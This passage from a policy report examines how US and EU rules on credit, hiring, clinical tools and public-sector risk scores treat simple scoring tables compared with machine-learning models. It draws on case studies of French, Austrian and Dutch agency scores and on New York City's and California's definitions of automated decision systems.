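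Complex models make it harder to identify the reasons for a credit decision. In June 2022, the CFPB told lenders in Circular 2022-03 that they still had to give specific reasons if they used complex algorithms, including AI and machine learning, in any part of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It also withdrew Circular 2024-06, on algorithmic scores that employers buy about workers.

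These were two of the 67 documents that the bureau withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which explained to consumer lawyers how they could still use the withdrawn documents in court. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal "is not necessarily final". The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, and the circular had only explained how that duty applied to complex models.

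### The end of the effects test in Regulation B

A bigger change, in 2026, concerned the "effects test" that Regulation B had referred to since 1977. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that hurt a protected group more than others, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. It matters for scoring because a scoring table can disadvantage a group without including race or sex as a variable.

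The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) says the bureau went against 50 years of consistent authority. Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, said in Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* that courts might reject the rule.

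Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and states such as New Jersey have their own laws. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) therefore predicts that the CFPB's rule will matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Lenders rely heavily on scorecards for all three. An applicant refused a credit card still learns which factors counted, but federal regulators no longer ask whether those factors put one group at an unjustified disadvantage.

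### Hiring and the four-fifths comparison

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC adopted with three other agencies, define a selection procedure as any measure, combination of measures or procedure that an employer uses as a basis for an employment decision. The definition extends from written tests to casual interviews and unscored application forms. So it covers the call centre's Table A, a keyword filter that a recruiter wrote and a minimum of three years' experience.

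Under the four-fifths rule, the agencies divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Suppose the call centre interviews the 50 highest-scoring of its 200 applicants.

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 120 | 34 | 28.3% |
| Women | 80 | 16 | 20.0% |

The ratio is 20.0/28.3, or 0.71. Because this is less than 0.8, the agencies would generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact on women. New York's bias audit uses a similar ratio, but only for tools that meet the city's definition.

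The ratio is unstable when the numbers are small. If the call centre had interviewed 18 women and 32 men, the ratio would have been 0.84. The guidelines therefore take statistical significance into account. The gap between 28.3% and 20.0% is about 1.3 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 2,000 applicants, the same gap would be 4.2 standard errors, which would be very hard to attribute to chance. A gap that passes the four-fifths rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant.

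An employer can defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by validating it, which means showing that it relates to the job. The employer can show that scores predict performance, that the test resembles the work, or that it measures a trait the job requires. The guidelines apply regardless of a table's origin, but the origin affects what evidence is available. The call centre fitted Table B to records of who stayed for a year, and the guidelines accept length of service as a measure of success if the employer can show that it matters. The managers who wrote Table A would have to collect such records or rely on the typing test's resemblance to the job. The call centre may also need stronger evidence because it ranks applicants instead of using a pass mark.

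The guidelines do not cover discrimination by age or disability. Agencies look first at the overall result of the hiring process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they normally leave the individual steps alone. A score that disadvantages women could therefore escape the agencies' attention if later interviews favoured them. But the Supreme Court held in 1982 that a balanced final result does not defeat an individual's claim.

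### What has happened to enforcement since 2025

In May 2023 the EEOC published guidance that applied the 1978 guidelines to algorithms. Under the guidance, software could be a selection procedure, employers could use the four-fifths rule as a rough check, and they could be liable for a tool a vendor had built. The commission took the guidance off its website in January 2025. The removal did not narrow the definition of a selection procedure, which does not depend on technology.

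The change in enforcement priorities mattered more. An April 2025 executive order directed all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the order also directed the Justice Department and the EEOC's chair to find and stop enforcement that relied on the theory. The EEOC's enforcement plan, which sets priorities through 2029, calls for a crackdown on disparate-impact theories, according to HR Dive.

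On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the guidelines unlawful. Its *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for effects alone pressures employers to take race into account. It criticises the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" requirements for a study showing that a test predicts performance. In its view, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can create liability. Almost any points table would pass that standard, including one that managers wrote without looking at any records.

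The opinion also requires a worker to prove that an equally effective alternative would have less impact. This is easier to prove for scoring rules than for most practices, because an expert can build a second scoring table and compare the two. In the Fraunhofer experiment, two credit scorecards had almost the same overall accuracy but treated some borrowers differently. But the Office of Legal Counsel would let the employer win whenever the alternative's cost or effectiveness was "reasonably debatable", and a small difference in accuracy is nearly always debatable.

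The opinion does not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue, and an employer that stopped checking its selection rates in response to the opinion could face a private claim. Former EEOC leaders consider the opinion a risk to employers, according to the headline of Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

The guidelines were still in effect in June, as the opinion noted, but they may soon be rescinded. The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), has removed references to them from its hiring regulations. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the rescission would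 not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December.

### Clinical tools and the kidney equation

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied it to "patient care decision support tools", meaning any automated or non-automated tool that supports clinical decisions. The rule therefore covers paper tools as well as software. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* gives the example of a triage flowchart, which HHS included in response to comments.

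An equation for kidney function shows what the rule is aimed at. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. For a man with a raised level, a widely used equation from 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.4, the equation gives a result of 22.3 if he is Black and 19.2 if he is not. In the US, patients who are not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant when their result falls to 20, so this man would qualify only if he were not Black.

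The kidney equation's 1.159 multiplier for Black patients came from data in which Black participants had better measured kidney function on average at the same creatinine level. Specialists published a version without race in 2021, and the US transplant network banned race-based estimates the following year. A hospital that kept the old equation would have to address it under section 1557, whether the equation ran in software or a doctor used a printed chart. The health IT rule, by contrast, depended on whether a tool had learned from data.

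Beyond the general ban on discrimination, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Both duties have applied since 1 May 2025. They cover many simple scores, including CHADS₂, which gives a point for an age of 75 or more. The rule doesn't ban that point, since age raises the risk of stroke, but the hospital has to know that the score uses age and consider whether this is justified. The rule doesn't cover administrative tools, such as those for billing and scheduling.

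A federal court in Mississippi vacated part of the 2024 rule in October 2025, and HHS (2026) published a notice about the decision on 2 June 2026. LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination* (2026) explains that the vacated provisions had expanded the definition of sex discrimination. The decision gives hospitals no reason to ignore discrimination by race, age or disability in clinical tools, so the duties that concern the kidney equation appear to remain in force.

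How actively HHS will enforce them is less certain. Several other departments, including Transportation, Agriculture and Labor, ended disparate-impact liability under their rules for recipients of federal money in mid-2026, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. That change should affect the kidney equation less than most scores, because the equation uses race openly, so a patient would not have to rely on statistics about its effects.

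### The SCHUFA ruling in the EU

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A bank whose software rejects everyone who scores below 590 makes such a decision whichever of the example tables it uses, because the article does not mention inference or learning. The article does not cover a decision by a clerk who adds up the points on paper and considers the result.

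Credit agencies argued that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions did not cover them, because they only supply scores and the banks decide. SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency, argued this in a case brought by a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but withheld the details, including the weights, as a trade secret. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice.

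On 7 December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted, the applicant would have to ask the bank to explain a score that it had not calculated and could not explain. The agency could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

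Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the result. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court ruled in Case C-203/22 that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

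The protection depends heavily on the words "draws strongly", which the Court did not define. In that case, the referring court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost every case. It is unclear whether a bank draws strongly on the agency's score if it gives that score 30% of the weight in its own table. The agency's duties also depend on how its customers use the score, so the same number could be a decision when sent to one bank but not another. New York's and Colorado's reliance tests raise the same problem, but here the company with the duty may be unable to see how much its customers rely on the score.

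A bank can also avoid Article 22 by having an officer make a genuine decision. Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026, closes part of that gap for consumer credit. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and a human review when the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis of the decision. The directive also covers Table A.

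### Duties that an AI statute would add

| Duty | Regulation B | Uniform Guidelines | Section 1557 rule | GDPR Article 22 and related rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people in advance about the tool | no | no | no | yes |
| Explain the result | yes, for refusals | no | no | yes |
| Offer a human review | no | no | no | usually |
| Check for bias | no | yes | inputs only | not expressly |
| Have an independent audit | no | no | no | no |

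Under Regulation B, the applicant with 585 points learns about the late payment but has no right to have a person review the application. The Colorado act would add advance notice, a description of the tool's part in the refusal and, in some cases, a human review.

A call centre applicant gets even less from the Uniform Guidelines, which require records and validation but no notice or explanation to the applicant. New York's law would also require notice, an independent auditor and published results. Section 1557 gives patients no right to learn that a doctor used the kidney equation, and it does not require hospitals to test how accurate a tool is for different groups.

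The GDPR comes closest to an AI statute in the rights it gives individuals, but it does little to control how a developer builds a score. The AI Act would add duties to manage risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. Article 86 of the Act, which applies only to AI systems, would also give people a right to an explanation when a person makes the decision based on a high-risk system's output. Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover that situation. So if a recruiter uses Table A to help choose whom to interview and makes a genuine decision, a rejected applicant has no right to an explanation under either article.

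## Harm from simple scores and gaps in coverage

Outsiders have examined simple scores that public agencies built for benefit recipients in France, job seekers in Austria and students in the Netherlands. They found that each score put groups protected by discrimination law at a disadvantage, although the French agency disputes that its score discriminates. The Dutch score used only three facts about each person. Banks argue that a simple scoring rule carries less risk than a complex model because people can see how it works.

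### The French benefits score

Cnaf, the fund that runs France's family and housing benefits, has used a risk score since 2010 to choose which households to check for overpayments. *Le Monde* obtained source code for three versions of the score and analysed it with Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* focuses on the version Cnaf used from 2014 to 2020, a logistic regression with 33 variables.

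Cnaf fitted the weights to the results of random checks, so they do not merely reflect whom inspectors already suspected. The software adds up a household's weights, each between −0.81 and 0.89, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1 with the same equation that lenders use. A high score here means a likely overpayment. The journalists took 0.6 as an approximate threshold for an investigation, because 89% of the households the model flagged scored at least that high.

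Low disposable income, disability benefits, divorce and children over 18 all raised the score, while a high income lowered it sharply. The journalists constructed profiles and calculated average scores of 0.33 for a family with a stable income and 0.66 for a person who worked and received disability benefits. Real households of each kind may score higher or lower.

Some of the ranges produced odd results. A household that had last emailed Cnaf three or four months earlier scored higher than one that had written more recently or longer ago. The timing of that one email could be enough to raise a household's score from 0.52 to 0.6, which requires its total to rise by only about 0.33.

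Inspectors can visit a flagged household without notice, question its neighbours and go through its bank records. Of the more than 700,000 investigations triggered by the model since 2019, 35% ended with the household repaying money, and 17% found that Cnaf owed the household money. In random checks from 2016 and 2017, about 15% of households owed money. The model therefore found overpayments roughly twice as often as random checks did, though the figures cover different years. Still, nearly two-thirds of the households it flagged had nothing to repay.

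The journalists could not test whether the groups with high scores received more overpayments. Cnaf believes that single parents do, and in the minutes of its ethics committee, *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), it attributes this to complicated benefits that are easy to declare wrongly. This may well explain why single parents score high, but a single parent who has declared everything correctly is still more likely to be inspected than a couple who have done the same.

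Cnaf introduced a new score in January 2026. According to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), it kept logistic regression because the method is easy to read and explain. The new score leaves out nationality, gender, address, contacts with the fund and earlier checks. It combines two regressions, with 17 and 11 variables, for periods before and after France began to fill in income declarations automatically.

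These changes seem to have had little effect on who scores high. Cnaf compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with all recipients, and the committee's minutes record no large differences between the old and new models for most of the benefits and groups studied. The new score still uses income and benefit amounts, which vary with family type and disability.

Fifteen organisations challenged the score in October 2024 before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and ten more have since joined. La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case, reports in its statement *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the national ombudsman found serious discrimination. The group expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

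The French score resembles Table B because its weights came from a regression. It would be closer to Table C if an algorithm also set the ranges, but Lighthouse Reports could not establish how Cnaf chose the ranges.

### Austria's employment score

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, built a statistical model to sort job seekers into three groups by their prospects of finding work. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes the model's purpose as making counselling more efficient and labour market programmes more effective. The AMS planned to give most of the support to the middle group and to send the group with the lowest prospects to outside providers instead of offering it the usual measures.

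The Austrian employment agency's model was a set of logistic regressions, which makes it the same kind of rule as Table B. *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem* (Kayser-Bril, 2019) reported that the model gave women and disabled people lower scores. According to Allhutter's lecture slides, newly unemployed people with incomplete records fell into the lowest group almost twice as often as those with complete records. Newly unemployed women fell into it about twice as often as men.

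The regression probably captured real disadvantage, since women and disabled people do face worse treatment in the labour market. The harm comes from using that measurement to allocate help. A lower score could benefit a woman if it moved her from the top group to the middle one, where she would get more support, but she would lose that support if it moved her from the middle group to the bottom one.

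Kopf, the head of the AMS, did not deny that the model discriminated. He replied that the service spent half its resources on women and that women were underrepresented in the lowest group, according to Digital Watch's *Discriminatory employment algorithm towards women and disabled*. His reply is compatible with Allhutter's figure, which covers only people at the start of unemployment. The Austrian data protection authority declared the system illegal in August 2020, according to an update to Kayser-Bril's article.

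### Three facts about Dutch students

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get about €200 more a month in grants. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk score to help decide which recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. According to PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024), the score was based on three criteria, and students scored higher if they were in vocational education, were younger or lived closer to their parents. Investigators then chose whom to visit at home.

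DUO did not use ethnicity or nationality, but the three criteria were related to them. A lawyer for several students pointed out that students from ethnic minorities more often live with a brother or an aunt, which the law allows. Suppose inspectors visit every young vocational student who lives near their parents. If these students make up 30% of one group and 15% of another, the first group gets twice as many visits per student, even if both groups are equally honest.

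The consultancy PwC concluded that the system had discriminated indirectly against students from ethnic minorities, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. Researchers later obtained official figures on migration background, which suggested that the bias was stronger than PwC had indicated, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which covers more than 250,000 students, also found signs of the disparity without using data on anyone's background. Its method searches for clusters of similar students whom the score treats differently from the rest.

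A survey of lawyers found an even more lopsided pattern in court. The student had a migration background in 367 of 376 cases (98%), and DUO lost about one case in four, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023). Only 32 of the 70 lawyers supplied information, so the 98% may not hold for all cases. It also reflects the investigators' choices and the home visits, not just the score.

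DUO's score most closely resembles Table A. The score had only three criteria, and DUO could not properly justify giving some students higher scores, which suggests that officials set the points by judgement. But human selection without a score had similar problems. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that people already knew in 2010 that DUO's staff mainly chose vocational students with foreign-sounding surnames for home visits.

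### Which definitions would cover the three scores

If the four definitions applied in these countries and to these agencies, they would treat the techniques as follows.

| Score | Closest table | EU AI Act | New York City | Colorado's 2026 act | OMB's memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French benefits | B | disputed | probably | yes | very probably |
| Austrian employment | B | disputed | probably | yes | very probably |
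| Dutch student grants | A | no | no | yes | no |

The Dutch score had the fewest inputs of the three, and official statistics confirm its disparity, but only Colorado's definition covers it. ONC's definition for medical software would also exclude it if no one derived the points from training data. The banks read paragraph 42 of the European Commission's guidelines as excluding logistic regression. If a court agreed, the AI Act would cover none of the three European scores.

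At a later step, Colorado's act also excludes fraud prevention from the decisions it regulates, so it would probably not cover DUO's score. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies to the French score, because Cnaf says it looks for errors of all kinds, including honest ones. The exclusion would not affect the Austrian score, which had nothing to do with fraud.

The reliance tests in New York and Colorado would raise a separate dispute over how much inspectors rely on the French score. Cnaf says that its inspectors make the decision and consider other information. The organisations suing it quote minutes of a November 2025 meeting, which record that inspectors check almost all households in the top 1% of scores because their software lists households in order of score. In *Mémoire en observations*, a brief for the organisations, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh (2026) argues from this that the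 score largely determines who faces a check. A ranking can have that effect even if inspectors never see the score.

Cursor's *State Commission* reports that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission recommended ending data-driven profiling in public services and warned against filtering people by postcode, education or income. The recommendation does not depend on how an agency makes its score, and it seems broad enough to cover a score like DUO's.

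### California's empty inventory

Agencies can also leave a score off a required list when the definition covers it. A 2023 California law requires the state to list its high-risk automated decision systems every year. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The law's definition of an automated decision system is very close to New York City's. Like that one, it includes processes derived from statistical modeling.

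The first inventory, in the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), contained no systems. The department had contacted 204 agencies, and none of the 198 that responded reported one. Yet CalMatters (2025) pointed out that the corrections department was giving most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending. At the end of 2020, the employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after using software that scored claims for fraud. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

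Jonathan Porat, California's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies were responsible for interpreting the law. The technology department knew only what agencies reported, not how they used the software they had bought. Unemployment fraud scores should not have been a surprise. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, its sponsor had mentioned fraud detection in unemployment claims as an existing use.

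The next inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), listed six systems in use, including two tools for predicting reoffending and the unemployment fraud score. One of the tools, COMPAS, had been in use for at least a decade, and the definition had not changed. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the department said it had examined agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with them to ask questions.

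The inventory includes scores simple enough for staff to calculate by hand. The California Static Risk Assessment, for example, rates prisoners from 1 to 5 by age, gender and criminal record. Its developers chose the factors that best predict a new arrest, so it is probably a Table B or C. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community re-entry programmes. A second calculation combines the risk score with ratings of a parolee's housing, job and other circumstances to produce a recommendation on whether to end parole. If officials set those ratings by judgement, this second calculation is a Table A with a fitted score as one input.

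California's count of zero therefore came mainly from how agencies classified their own tools, though the technique mattered in at least one case. A health agency reported its funding portal and then withdrew it, partly because the portal did not use machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics to determine eligibility. The agency also said that the portal did not materially affect any individual.

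### Accuracy and disparity in simple and complex models

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, compared how simple and complex models performed on the same people, which case studies cannot do. The data were 20,000 loan applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive characteristics as inputs.

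| Model | AUROC | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| Model with adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

The disparate-impact ratio is the four-fifths comparison applied to loan approvals. Alcarva defined the disadvantaged group by ethnicity and social position. If the lender approved 60% of the other applicants, the regression would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group and the neural network about 35%. The simpler model had the smaller disparity, which supports the banks' argument to some extent, but its ratio was still well below 0.8.

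Alcarva also measured equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among applicants who turn out to be good borrowers. Under the regression, that rate was 16.5 percentage points lower for the disadvantaged group, so differences in repayment do not fully explain the disparity.

Correcting for bias made more difference than choosing a simpler model. Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to predict an applicant's group from the first model's output, and penalizes the first model when the prediction is correct. The model corrected this way was more accurate than the plain regression and less unequal, with a ratio of 0.84 compared with 0.67. Reweighing, which gives some past cases more weight during fitting, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUROC by 0.011. If the corrected model was a neural network, a rule that exempted regressions and regulated neural networks would have regulated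 it and exempted the more unequal regression.

The study covers one lender and one disadvantaged group. The ratio also depends on the cut-off for approval, so a stricter lender might get a different result from the same models. Lenders usually learn about repayment only from the people they accept, so it is hard to know whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Every model in the comparison learned from data, so the study cannot show how a Table A would have performed.

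Not all research finds that complex models increase disparity. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a 2021 study of a large UK credit dataset in which machine learning improved accuracy without systematically making outcomes less fair. The paper also describes a more recent finding that removing a variable and refitting the model may not restore fairness, because related variables can take its place. This probably happened in France, where Cnaf removed several sensitive variables but much the same groups still had high scores.

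The loss of accuracy from using a simple model also varies. The two Fraunhofer scorecards were almost equally accurate, but both ended in a logistic regression. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) added a more complex model to correct a regression's errors. This raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.776 on a Taiwanese credit dataset. A lender that keeps the simple model gives up that accuracy, which harms some of the people it wrongly refuses.

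### Whether a readable score is easier to correct

Defenders of simple scores can reply that errors are inevitable and that people can find and fix them faster in a table than in a neural network. The Austrian case supports this, although the AMS released only two of its 96 models. In 2018 it shared a paper with the weights of one of its regressions, critics could see that being a woman lowered the score, and the data protection authority acted about two years later.

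The French and Dutch scores lasted much longer.

| Score | First used | Outsiders learned how it worked | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2010 | 2023 for older versions, 2026 for the current one | new model in 2026, court case pending |
| Dutch | 2012 | 2023, through journalists | minister stopped it in 2023 |

Both agencies kept their scores secret, so the simplicity of the scores made little difference to the people affected. La Quadrature du Net's *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* reports that Cnaf refused to explain scores even to people it had investigated. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CAF*, a former director defended the algorithm by saying that "no one can explain why a file is targeted". That claim is wrong for a logistic regression, because anyone with the weights can add up what each fact contributed.

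A lawyer asked DUO, the Dutch student finance body, for its risk profile and never received it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023). The lawyer's client still avoided repaying €10,000. The lawyer suspected profiling because DUO had sent the accusation in a group email, and most of the 30 recipients belonged to ethnic minorities.

Access to the French code let the journalists calculate the effect of each answer and find the strange rule about emails. With a neural network, they would have had to run many tests and might have missed the rule. Readability therefore helps once outsiders can see the score.

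But reading a score does not show who is affected by it. A Dutch student could have checked all three criteria and found that DUO had recorded every fact correctly. Detecting the discrimination required data on the migration background of thousands of students, which DUO did not record and the national statistics office supplied only later. DUO could have commissioned such a check much earlier, but DutchNews.nl (2023) reported that a spokesman had told the broadcaster NOS that DUO had not officially evaluated its fraud strategy since 2012. Cnaf's director confirmed to Le Monde that the fund had never audited its models for bias.

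How easily a factual error in a simple score can be fixed depends partly on the agency's procedures, although such errors should be the easiest problem to fix. California's corrections department cannot change a prisoner's automated risk score, although its staff can calculate the same score by hand. A prisoner who finds a mistake has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

In France, correcting an income record can raise a household's risk score. One of Cnaf's two new regressions counts downward corrections to the income figures that the state fills in. According to the ethics committee's minutes, two corrections of at least €150 each multiply a household's risk of being in the model's target group by 2.9. Cnaf says that such corrections are rare and usually wrong, but a household whose correction is right gets the same increase in its score.

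These cases show that a score's simplicity helps people only if the agency discloses how the score works and someone compares its effects on different groups. As of February 2026, for example, Cnaf had not disclosed the weights of the model it used until the end of 2025, the version in use when the organisations sued. AI statutes can require both disclosure and comparison, so exempting simple scores could remove the duties that would make their simplicity useful. The cases cannot show how common such problems are, because they came to light only when someone eventually obtained documents or data. The long delays also do not show that simple scores are harder to correct than complex ones, since a secret neural network might have lasted just as long.

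## The case against wide definitions

A definition wide enough to cover the Dutch student score, which used three criteria, can also cover a lot of ordinary office software. When it does, organisations spend money documenting tools that pose no threat, regulators have less time for the tools that do, and people argue about the law's scope instead of its duties. Officials and businesses often use the spreadsheet as their example when they make this objection, as they did in New York City in 2019.

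### A task force without a definition

In August 2017, New York City Council member James Vacca introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials doubted that publishing the code was feasible and feared that people would game the systems. The Council then reduced the bill to one that created a task force on "automated decision systems". Local Law 49 of 2018 defined these as "computerized implementations of algorithms" that agencies use to make decisions or assist in making them, and mentioned machine learning only as an example.

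The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) found this definition hard to work with. Its final report gives the example of an employee who uses a spreadsheet formula to total some data. Read literally, the law might cover that spreadsheet, and perhaps an internet search too. At a hearing in April 2019, officials told the Council that the wording could even include calculators, according to a press report reproduced on the website techyes.

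The task force's members disagreed about how much this mattered. Some preferred a broad definition because a narrower one might leave out relevant tools. Others thought a broad definition would distract the city from the systems the Council had in mind and make any recommendations impossible to carry out. After discussing alternatives for months without agreeing on one, they kept the statutory definition and recommended that a new central office help agencies rank their tools by priority. The criteria included a tool's effect on people's liberty or finances, its complexity, and its use of machine learning or personal information. A simple sum would presumably rank low, but the task force left the ranking rules to the new office.

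The best-documented drawback of the wide definition is how long the task force spent on it. *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), a critical history that Rashida Richardson edited for the AI Now Institute, records that the task force spent the autumn of 2018 and the following winter mainly on the definition. By April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed them, the members had not agreed on a definition or reviewed any of the city's systems, though they eventually reviewed four.

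The wording was only partly to blame. Members from outside government had repeatedly asked which systems the city used, but officials had no plans to produce a list. With a list of 20 real tools, the members could have discussed which ones needed oversight and worried less about hypothetical spreadsheets.

### The critics' answer

Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of AI Now, accepted that a spreadsheet could be an automated decision system. In a statement quoted in MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, Whittaker argued that whether a tool counts as one should depend on its context and purpose. An agency might use one spreadsheet to plan a staff party and another to weight the factors in a benefit claim, and only the second would need oversight.

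The coalition behind Richardson's 2019 history proposed a similar definition. It covered software and processes that aim to automate, aid or replace human decisions, including tools whose scores or predictions agencies use in decisions that affect human welfare. Agencies could exclude trivial tools, such as "short-lived Microsoft Excel formulae", but would have to publish what they excluded and why, and the public could challenge an exclusion. An agency could exclude a whole category instead of listing thousands of spreadsheets one by one.

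Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, proposed two definitions for different kinds of law. The wide one, for inventories and task forces that find out what agencies use, lists 25 activities, from predicting and scoring to merging and calculating. The narrow one, for bans, audits and other demanding rules, covers computation that aids or replaces government decisions affecting opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. Software that applies Table A to benefit claims would meet both definitions, because neither requires a tool to have learned from data.

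The narrow definition only partly answers the officials' objection, because a spreadsheet that adds up a claimant's income to check eligibility still aids a decision about access to benefits. Richardson would therefore allow exemptions, but only after a review of how agencies use each type of software. Email spam filters can be exempt even though they classify messages statistically, because agencies do not use them to make decisions about the public. Accounting software needs closer review, since an agency may use it to choose whom to lay off or which services to cut. Richardson warns that blanket exemptions encourage developers to redesign products to avoid the law. However, reviewing each type of software takes staff time, which the officials could reasonably consider another drawback of a wide definition.

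The city later adopted a narrower definition for its own inventory. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 35* (2022) requires agencies to report "algorithmic tools" every year. It covers tools that come from machine learning, predictive analytics or similar data analysis and help with decisions that materially affect the public. The law excludes basic tools such as calculators and spreadsheets. The exclusion ends with the condition that a tool "does not materially affect" the public's rights or benefits, but it is unclear whether that condition applies to every tool listed or only to the last item, internal management tools. If it applies only to the last, an agency could leave out an influential scorecard just because it is in a spreadsheet.

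New York City agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026). One is a model that helps the children's services agency choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year for extra review. A city can easily manage a list of 86 tools. But these figures do not show how many tools the 2018 definition would have covered. Agencies also decide for themselves what to report, and 39 of the 58 that took part for 2025 reported nothing.

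### How California narrowed its definition

California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) apply to businesses, so an overly wide definition would cost companies money. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), began with a wide definition. Its draft of 8 March (CPPA, 2024) covered technology that processes personal information and uses computation to execute a decision, replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it. This included technology that produced a score a human reviewer treated as a key factor.

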